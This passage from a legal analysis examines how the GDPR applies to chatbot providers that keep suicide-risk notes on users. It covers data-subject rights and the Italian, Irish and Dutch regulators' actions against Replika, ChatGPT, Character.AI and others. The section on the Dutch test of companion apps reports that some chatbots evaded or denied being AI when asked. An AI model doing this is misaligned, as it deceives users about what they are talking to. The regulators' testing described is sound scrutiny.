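| Necessity | Plausible, if tests show that notes find people whom in-session detection misses | Weak, because no published study shows that remarks from many months ago improve detection |
| Risks to users | A wrong note can distort replies for up to 35 days; a leak reveals private remarks | A wrong score can distort replies for years; a leak exposes every account |
| Measures | Automatic deletion, separate storage, notes that users can check and delete | Encryption and restricted access, which don't make the score any easier to check |
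| Remaining risk | Moderate: some wrong notes, and some slow declines missed | High: a permanent health rating for everyone |

The provider can estimate part of this risk. If each weekly scan wrongly flags a new random 1% of the people not at risk, as assumed earlier, about 48,900 of them will have at least one note at any time, as will most of the 1,500 people at risk. A leak would therefore expose around 50,000 people under the first design and a million under the second.

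However, this estimate favours the notes, because a threshold low enough to flag the woman would produce far more of them. The provider has to assess the threshold it will actually use. If half of all users ended up with a note, the design's effects would no longer be moderate.

Under Article 36, as interpreted in the 2017 guidelines, the provider must consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing only if a high risk remains after the planned measures. The article itself refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", which, read literally, could require consultation even when the measures would solve the problem.

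The authority has up to eight weeks to advise the provider in writing if it thinks the plan would break the law. It can add six weeks for a complex case and pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also prohibit the processing. The provider can't treat a lack of reply as approval, and the authority can't grant an Article 9 exception that the provider lacks. A provider that wants the lasting score would do better to redesign it with dates and automatic deletion than to seek permission.

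### What the Irish authority found

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many large technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how the DPC supervised about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. OpenAI was among the companies involved. The DPC's discussions with companies are generally voluntary, mostly take place before launch and don't end in approval.

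Transparency was the most frequent problem and appeared in 72% of the DPC's recommendations, according to William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026). The other issues in the top five were technical and organisational measures, privacy by design, data minimisation and legal basis. Of the products that launched in 2024 and 2025 after discussions with the DPC, 59% received recommendations, with a median of three. Over five years, companies delayed or cancelled nine launches after the DPC intervened, while 95% of the products launched without a delay attributable to it. That could mean either that companies fixed most problems in time or that the DPC asked for too little.

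Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) explains that a common fault in companies' documents was a general claim of compliance without evidence or reasoning. "We keep safety notes no longer than necessary" would be such a claim. A regulator can check a provider's reasoning much more easily if the assessment states how long the notes are kept, the tests supporting that period and the results for shorter periods.

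The DPC also expects companies to revisit their assessments after launch. Since 2023 it has asked developers of large language models for reports that compare their original assessments with real-world data. In January 2025, while monitoring a live chatbot, the DPC found that mobile users without a subscription couldn't opt out of AI training, which potentially affected 7.7 million people in the European Economic Area. The company fixed the fault by February and promised not to train on data collected while the opt-out was missing. A written assessment could easily have listed the opt-out as a safeguard while it wasn't working.

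A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) sets out the DPC's advice on three matters that also affect risk profiles:

- On minimisation, the DPC recommends removing identifying details from training data where possible. This helps little with safety notes, which the chatbot has to match to a user.
- On children, it wants explanations suited to their age. It also wants companies to leave children's data, and accounts of uncertain age, out of AI training. Users who turn 18 should get notice and a chance to object before training on their data begins.
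- On automated decisions, it warns that a human who triggers the process or hears appeals doesn't necessarily take a system outside Article 22. Companies must examine each phase separately.

Much of this advice concerns model training, so it isn't a complete guide to suicide detection. But the warning about automated decisions also applies to account locks and alerts.

### Being told that a profile exists

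Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person, including the woman's messages, and Article 14 covers data it obtains in other ways. In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Hungarian COVID-19 certificates, the CJEU treated data that a controller generates itself as falling under Article 14. A safety note seems to fall under Article 14 too, because the woman supplied her remarks but the provider generated the assessment of them.

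Under both articles, the provider must explain its purpose and legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights the user has. The DPC also expects companies to explain the risks. A notice might therefore warn that the detector is often wrong and that a wrong note can make the chatbot more cautious for up to 35 days.

If OpenAI introduced its safety summaries in the EU, it would have to tell users how long it keeps them, or at least how it decides how long to keep them. This is easy to overlook. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report* describes how the DPC raised transparency and retention concerns about a chatbot at Etsy, an online marketplace. Etsy then added an explicit mention of retention periods to its privacy policy.

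The provider can give this information at sign-up and need not repeat what the user already knows. The woman may therefore know that the provider writes safety notes but not learn on day 33 that it has written one about her. To find out, she has to ask or check her settings, if they show the note.

Her brother is in a worse position. Article 14 in principle entitles him to notice if the chatbot stores an entry about his health, but the provider usually has no way to contact him. The article waives individual notice when it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the provider protects his interests in other ways. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) raises a similar concern that people who write to a user are unlikely to know an agent is connected to the user's private mailbox. A provider can avoid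 most of the problem by not storing health details about named relatives.

### Seeing the profile

Article 15 entitles the woman to a copy of her personal data, including what the provider has inferred about her. The EDPB's guidelines on access expressly mention algorithmic results and the results of health assessments. An export with all her chats but no safety notes would therefore be incomplete. If the system has already discarded a result from in-session detection, the provider has no copy of that result to give her.

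The woman doesn't have to give a reason for requesting her data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist, and the CJEU held that he was entitled to a first copy free of charge. In a case about Austria's postal service the same year, the Court held that people can generally ask for the actual recipients of their data, not merely the categories, so the woman can find out whether the provider sent an alert to her sister.

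The provider normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it can request further proof of identity. This matters because a violent partner with access to a user's phone could use an access request to read about the user's distress.

### Correcting an opinion about one's own mind

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Correcting a wrong address is simple, but a suicide-risk label is an opinion about something only the user can experience. The closest precedent is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), which concerned an examiner's comments on exam answers.

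Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam four times and asked to see his script. The Irish authority rejected his complaint because it didn't consider the script personal data. The CJEU disagreed, but it ruled that candidates can't demand the correction of wrong answers, as Mondaq's *ECJ examination answers are personal data* explains. The answers record what the candidate knew on the day, so even a wrong answer can be accurate data. The data would be inaccurate if two candidates' scripts were mixed up, or if the examiner's comments didn't reflect the examiner's actual assessment.

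Suppose the woman reads on day 50 that the system noted an "elevated suicide risk" on day 33, and replies that she was never suicidal. If her brother was using her account or the note misquotes her, the provider has to correct it. If the note only records that the detector flagged her message, it remains true even if the detector was wrong. It also doesn't become false because she now feels better. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* concludes from the judgment that data tied to a particular time don't become inaccurate merely because the person later changes.

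That reasoning doesn't apply to a score that guides the chatbot today. An exam script is meant to measure knowledge on one day, whereas the score is meant to describe her risk now. If she has since found work and is sleeping well, a score still based on what she wrote on day 33 may be inaccurate for its purpose, even if it is called an opinion.

Deciding whether she was at risk in the first place is harder. She knows her own mind better than software can infer it, but people in danger sometimes deny it, so the provider can't treat a denial as proof. But when only one flag in eight is right, her explanation will usually be better evidence than the flag. In *Deldits* (2025), about a transgender refugee's entry in a Hungarian register, the CJEU allowed the authority to ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but not for proof of surgery. By analogy, a provider probably shouldn't demand a psychiatrist's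 certificate before correcting a label that software produced from three remarks.

Even if the user and the provider disagree about the facts, the user can add a statement under Article 16, such as "I was joking about my family." Under Article 18, she can require the provider to stop using the disputed note while it checks whether the note is accurate, with a few exceptions. If the provider corrects or deletes the note after alerting her sister, Article 19 normally requires it to tell the sister. This won't prevent the sister's initial alarm, but it may keep her from worrying for months.

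### Erasing and objecting

Deletion is often simpler than arguing about accuracy. If the profile depends on explicit consent, the user can withdraw it and ask the provider to erase the profile under Article 17. She can also demand erasure when the provider no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. The provider may keep what it needs to defend a legal claim, but it can't continue using that material to adjust the chatbot's replies.

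Erasure, like an expiry date, has to apply to derived data too, so a request to erase everything about her mental health covers the chats, the summary and any safety note.

The right to object under Article 21 applies only when the Article 6 basis is legitimate interests or a public task. If a user objects, the provider has to stop the processing unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Preventing suicide might well be such a ground, but this doesn't help a provider that also relies on explicit consent under Article 9. Withdrawing that consent is the stronger right, because the user doesn't have to give a reason and the provider can't weigh its own grounds against the withdrawal.

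The DPC's advice on objections to AI training would be sensible here too. The DPC expects the choice to work on every device, and it treats misleading wording or a hard-to-reach form as an unacceptable "chilling effect". A provider could show a helpline number when a user turns off detection, but warning users that turning it off puts their lives in danger would make the choice much less free.

### Why a risk score is not portable

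Article 20 lets people take data to another service in a machine-readable form, but only data they "provided" to the first company. Under the authorities' 2017 guidelines, this includes data the company observes, such as a record of someone's activity, but not conclusions it draws from that data, such as an assessment of a user's health.

The woman can therefore move her chats to another chatbot if the provider processes them by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. She can't demand the transfer of her score, though she can get a copy of it under Article 15. The lack of a right to transfer the score does little harm, since few people would want one company's suicide-risk score to determine how the next company treats them. However, the new provider could recreate the score from the transferred chats, so it needs her separate consent first.

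### When disclosure might do harm

A provider may have good-faith reasons for keeping its notes secret, since users who read them could become upset or learn to hide their distress.

The GDPR has no general exception for information that might distress the person who asks for it. Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict people's rights for their own protection, if this is necessary and proportionate. Irish regulations from 2022 use this power to restrict access to health data when access would be likely to seriously harm the person's physical or mental health. A controller that isn't a health practitioner must consult one first. The UK has a similar rule, and there a company that isn't a health professional generally also needs an opinion from one before it discloses health data that the person doesn't already know.

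Ordinary distress doesn't meet this test. Withholding a note that only repeats the woman's own words would be especially hard to justify, because she already knows what she wrote. The provider can show her the note with a link to someone she can talk to.

The fear that users will hide their distress is a weak legal argument for not telling them about the profiling. Article 14 does allow a company to withhold notice that would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, but Article 13, which covers the messages themselves, has no such exception, and users can't give explicit consent to a profile they don't know about. Companies have similarly argued that offenders could evade a fraud-detection system they know about. ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* quotes the DPC's reply that "no amount of post-processing transparency" replaces notice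 beforehand. The argument for secrecy is even weaker when the system is meant to help the person it monitors.

A provider can sometimes withhold details, such as its exact threshold, because Article 15(4) protects the rights of others, including trade secrets. If a user's sister told a reviewer something in confidence, the provider may be able to remove that passage and disclose the rest.

A provider should record anything it leaves out of its answer to an access request. Access requests were the most common subject of complaints to the DPC in 2025, at 42%, according to Mondaq's *A Record-Breaking Year*. The DPC expects organisations to list every document they withhold or redact, give their reasons and show that they weighed the interests involved. It is unlikely to accept a blanket refusal, so a provider worried about one sentence in a safety note should normally remove that sentence and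 send the rest.

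## What regulators have decided about chatbot providers

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has fined the makers of Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI in cases concerning privacy notices, legal bases, age checks and impact assessments. A court in Rome later annulled the ChatGPT fine. None of the cases concerned a suicide-risk profile, so a provider can only infer from them how a regulator would treat its safety notes.

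### Replika

Replika is an app from the American company Luka. Users create a virtual companion and choose whether it acts as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka advertised the app as a way to track mood and calm anxiety, which encouraged the kind of conversation in which signs of mental illness appear.

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It didn't block users who said they were children, and some of its replies were sexually explicit (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). When it announced the order, the Garante also said that an app that affects people's moods could increase the risks for anyone who is still growing up or emotionally fragile.

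Luka blocked Italian users and asked the Garante to lift the order. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend it on several conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered, put an age gate on every registration page and stop rejected minors from trying again with a new date of birth. It also had to make it easy for users to see, correct and delete their data, and submit a plan for keeping out under-18s.

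The Garante issued its final decision on 10 April 2025, assessing the service as it stood on the day of the block. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, including the development of its language model. The privacy policy was only in English, gave no retention periods and did not make clear that the service was for adults. The lack of age checks broke the principle of data minimisation and Articles 24 and 25, which cover appropriate safeguards and protection by design.

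The fine was 5 million euros, according to the EDPB's English summary, *AI*; the published text leaves out the amount. The Garante also gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults. For example, users could still change their date of birth after registering, and the 24-hour wait for rejected minors did not work in a private browser window. Luka had not answered the formal charges, but it later challenged the decision in court. The Garante's page still listed the challenge as pending in May 2026.

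The Garante found that Luka had failed to name its legal bases in time, and accepted that a later privacy policy had corrected this. It has not yet decided whether those bases were valid. It left that question, for the AI system's whole life cycle, to a separate inquiry. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Replika's chatbot maker faces EUR5 million sanction by Italian DPA* that the inquiry also covers Luka's measures to reduce risk.

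### What the Replika case implies for risk profiles

The Garante listed Article 9 among Luka's possible breaches in February 2023 but left it out of the formal charges a year later. It therefore fined Luka without ruling on the company's Article 9 defence, which was that it did not collect sensitive data and that users who shared such data spontaneously had given explicit consent. The Cologne court's judgment against Snap suggests that this defence is weak.

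Luka told the Garante that it used filters to recognise phrases and patterns linked to self-harm, and that the model might then change the subject or offer self-help resources. The Garante described this in-session detection without objecting. That does not imply approval, because the charges did not concern the filters and the Garante had no need to examine their legal basis.

In 2023 the Garante suggested that Luka could analyse users' language to find minors who had passed the age gate. In 2025 it criticised Luka because the app reacted only when users said outright that they were under 18, and ordered the company to correct this. So a data-protection authority has required a chatbot company to draw inferences from private conversations to protect people.

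A provider could cite this order in support of suicide detection, but the comparison has limits. A user's age is not health data, so an age check needs no Article 9 exception. Luka could also act on a sign of age at once, by asking the user to confirm their age, without building a record over several weeks.

The Garante found that Luka breached the data minimisation rule by failing to keep children out of a service meant only for adults, which did not need children's data. By the same reasoning, a provider that tells adults it profiles their mental-health risk, and has their consent, would still break the rule if it failed to check ages and so scored 15-year-olds too.

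The retention findings in the Luka case are the most relevant to chatbot memory. Luka said it kept chat data long enough for the chatbot to recall information and hold a seamless conversation. The Garante found that Luka's privacy policy gave neither retention periods nor the criteria for setting them. A notice that safety notes are kept "as long as they are useful" would probably fail for the same reason.

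### ChatGPT

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante opened the ChatGPT case after press reports about a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no evident legal basis for collecting their data to train its models and did not check users' ages.

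On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made several changes. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice and use consent or legitimate interests, instead of a contract, as its legal basis for training. It had to let people correct or delete their data and object to its use, even if they had never used ChatGPT. The Garante also required age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of that month.

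Decision 755 followed on 2 November 2024. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later annulled it, lists five alleged breaches:

- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the data breach of 20 March 2023.
- It could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began.
- Its privacy policy did not inform people properly.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

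The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. The Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

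The decision would have given providers very little guidance on risk profiles even if it had stood. The alleged breaches date from 2022 and 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory feature. The charge about training concerned the data used to train the models, not information the chatbot stored or inferred about a particular user.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome held that the Garante had lacked the power to impose the fine. The court accepted OpenAI's first objection, which concerned the one-stop-shop, and did not examine the other nine. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

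Under the one-stop-shop, the lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main EU establishment. It shares a draft decision with the other authorities concerned, which can object. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles disputes the authorities can't resolve. OpenAI had no lead authority when the Italian case began, but it gained one during the case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
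| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up its Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante imposes the temporary ban |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of the formal charges |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's DPC informs OpenAI that it recognises the subsidiary as an EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI |
| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the decision |

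The GDPR has no express rule on what happens to a pending case when a company gains an EU establishment. The court relied on a non-binding 2019 EDPB opinion that it considered authoritative. According to the opinion, a company that creates its main establishment during proceedings benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the case moves to the new lead authority. Only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. The Garante began its proceedings lawfully in January 2024, but in the court's view it should have sent them to Ireland the following month.

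The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches. It had sent Ireland the files on those but kept the files on breaches that ended before 15 February 2024. The opinion says it deals "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the opinion mentions continuing breaches because a company is more likely to gain an establishment during a long breach.

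The court also objected on practical grounds that the Garante's distinction would require an authority to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew whether it was allowed to examine the breach. Lawyers can disagree about whether a breach is over, and one company's case could be divided between several authorities. The court added that other national authorities with similar cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

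### The argument about an enforcement gap

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, a June 2026 article, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the judgment may leave some breaches without a regulator. The Irish authority's power to act as lead regulator comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The court explained why Italy had lost its power, but not how Ireland had gained power over conduct that had already ended.

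Critics of the Rome court's reasoning illustrate its possible effect with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no EU establishment. If the company set one up and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending cases would fail under the court's reasoning. The critics doubt that the new lead authority could punish what had happened in other countries before then.

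The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing supports them, because it refers to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none in 2022. But in its opinion, the EDPB directly addresses cases that begin without an EU establishment and says that they continue under the new lead authority. The EDPB also wanted the authority that decides a case to be able to enforce its decision, and Ireland is better placed to do that against a company with an Irish subsidiary. The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes a similar view to the court's in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), writing that the file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish authority will presumably examine the alleged breaches.

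The critics have the better argument about breaches that have already ended, because the opinion never explains where the power to punish them comes from. They suggest the CJEU may have to settle the point. The Rome judgment isn't open to an ordinary appeal, but the Garante could challenge it on points of law before Italy's Court of Cassation, which would normally have to refer an unsettled question of EU law to the CJEU. ADVANT Nctm wrote in June 2026 that the judgment had ended the Italian proceedings "for now" and mentioned no further challenge.

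The judgment does not order Ireland's DPC to do anything with the files. The DPC has supervised OpenAI's AI products, but that does not show that it is investigating how the company behaved in 2022 and 2023.

This gap would rarely matter for risk profiles. A provider that writes safety notes today does so continuously, and if its main establishment is in Ireland, the DPC is the lead authority. An Italian user could complain to the Garante about OpenAI's notes, but the Garante would normally have to pass the complaint to the DPC and comment on the DPC's draft decision. In an urgent case, the Garante can impose temporary measures in Italy for up to three months under Article 66.

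The rule matters more for small companion apps. Luka claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority its lead regulator. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka gave no company name or supporting documents. If Luka opened a genuine EU office before the separate inquiry ended, the Rome court's reasoning would require the Garante to hand that inquiry over.

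### Character.AI

The Garante adopted its decision on Character.AI, no. 487, on 3 July 2026. Users of the service chat with invented characters, many of them made by other users. The company had no EU establishment, but it had offered an Italian version since April 2024, so the GDPR applied and the Garante could act. The company appointed a representative in Ireland in May 2025, but a representative is not an establishment, so the one-stop-shop still did not apply.

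A legal commentary on Mondaq describes five breaches. One was the late appointment of that representative. Another was the company's failure to tell people, including those who had never used the service, that it had trained its models on their data, much of which came from the internet.

The findings on the privacy notice are more useful to a provider planning safety notes. The notice said the company "may" use people's data to train and improve its models. The Garante objected that Italian users could think the company was already training on their conversations, when it had not started. It also criticised the company for naming both consent and legitimate interests as the basis for personalised advertising, because users could not tell whether they had a right to withdraw consent or a right to object.

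A notice saying "we may assess your conversations for safety" could fail on the first point, since a user can't tell from it whether the provider keeps a risk profile about her. It could fail on the second if it listed consent, legitimate interests and vital interests together without stating which one applied. The Garante did not consider any notice about risk detection, but its reasoning does not depend on the subject of the notice.

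The Garante accepted that the GDPR doesn't prescribe a particular technology for age checks, but it tested whether the company's method worked. In April 2025, a tester who entered a 15-year-old's date of birth could register despite the age gate. Accounts of declared minors were public by default. A regulator that applied the same approach to safety notes would open a test account and check whether the notes disappeared on the promised date.

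The company's first impact assessment was dated 14 November 2024, the month the Garante opened its investigation. The company said it had assessed the risks internally before then. The Garante did not accept undocumented assessments and held that the company should have completed a formal one before it launched the service in September 2022. It pointed to the use of generative AI, the scale of the processing and the involvement of minors, and considered any one of these enough to require an assessment. This is stricter than the 2017 guidelines, under which processing usually has to meet two risk criteria before an assessment is required.

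The late assessment was also incomplete because it did not address important risks to minors. A provider that adds risk detection to a general chatbot after launch would therefore be unwise to rely on its launch assessment, which may not cover the risks of suicide-risk labels.

The fine was 158,000 euros, about 1% of the amount the Garante had demanded from OpenAI. Following the accompanying order may have cost more. The company had to bring its use of training data into line with the GDPR or delete the data, make minors' profiles private by default, repair its age checks and clarify its retention periods. It had 120 days to report back, until the end of October at the earliest, but it filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October. How much of the order it will carry out is uncertain.

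### The Dutch test of companion apps

For a report published in February 2025, the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested nine popular chatbot apps that offer companionship or help with mental-health problems. It found that most gave unreliable and sometimes harmful answers, and offered little or no referral to professional help in a crisis. The apps performed poorly in Dutch, and their English answers were also unsatisfactory.

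The authority also criticised features that made the apps seem human or encouraged people to keep using them. When a tester asked whether they were AI, some chatbots avoided the question or said they were not.

This was a study, so it established no breaches and led to no fines. It tested the apps' replies and did not examine what the companies stored about their users. A provider could fairly cite it as evidence that companion apps need better suicide detection, but it is weak support for a cross-session profile. The apps failed to respond properly to a crisis in the current conversation, and in-session detection could correct much of that without any record of earlier sessions.

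### The closest ruling on mental-health inference

None of these authorities has ruled in these cases on whether a provider may infer a user's mental health from chatbot memory, and neither the Cologne judgment nor the Belgian decision on training settles the question. The best-known chatbot cases all concern other issues, though an authority elsewhere may have dealt with a less publicized complaint of this kind.

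The nearest decision concerns Myndoor, an Italian start-up whose plug-in analyses employees' messages in Slack and Microsoft Teams to estimate their psychological stress. Employers can buy it for their staff and ask for a report on overall stress levels. Myndoor told inspectors in June 2025 that only one company was receiving these reports (Garante Privacy, 2026). It said it produced them weekly, and only if at least ten workers had the plug-in active at once. It also said the reports covered the client's whole workforce, not individual departments.

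The Garante closed the investigation on 14 May 2026 without establishing a breach, according to Digital Policy Alert, but issued a formal warning. The warning concerned the reports to employers and cited both the GDPR and the AI Act (PPC Land, 2026). Mondaq also mentions Article 113 of Italy's privacy code, which keeps in place a ban on employers investigating workers' opinions and other matters irrelevant to their professional ability.

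Myndoor's software, much like a cross-session profile, infers the writer's state of mind from ordinary messages. The outcome does not establish that such inference is lawful. The Garante's warning focused on what the employer receives, and an employer has a power over its staff that a chatbot company does not have over its users.

The warning is more relevant to shared alerts and to chatbots that employers provide. The Garante was concerned even about group figures that named nobody, because of who would read them. A provider that sells a workplace chatbot with safety notes should therefore be reluctant to give the employer a weekly count of distressed staff, even if the provider could safely keep the same count for its own tests.
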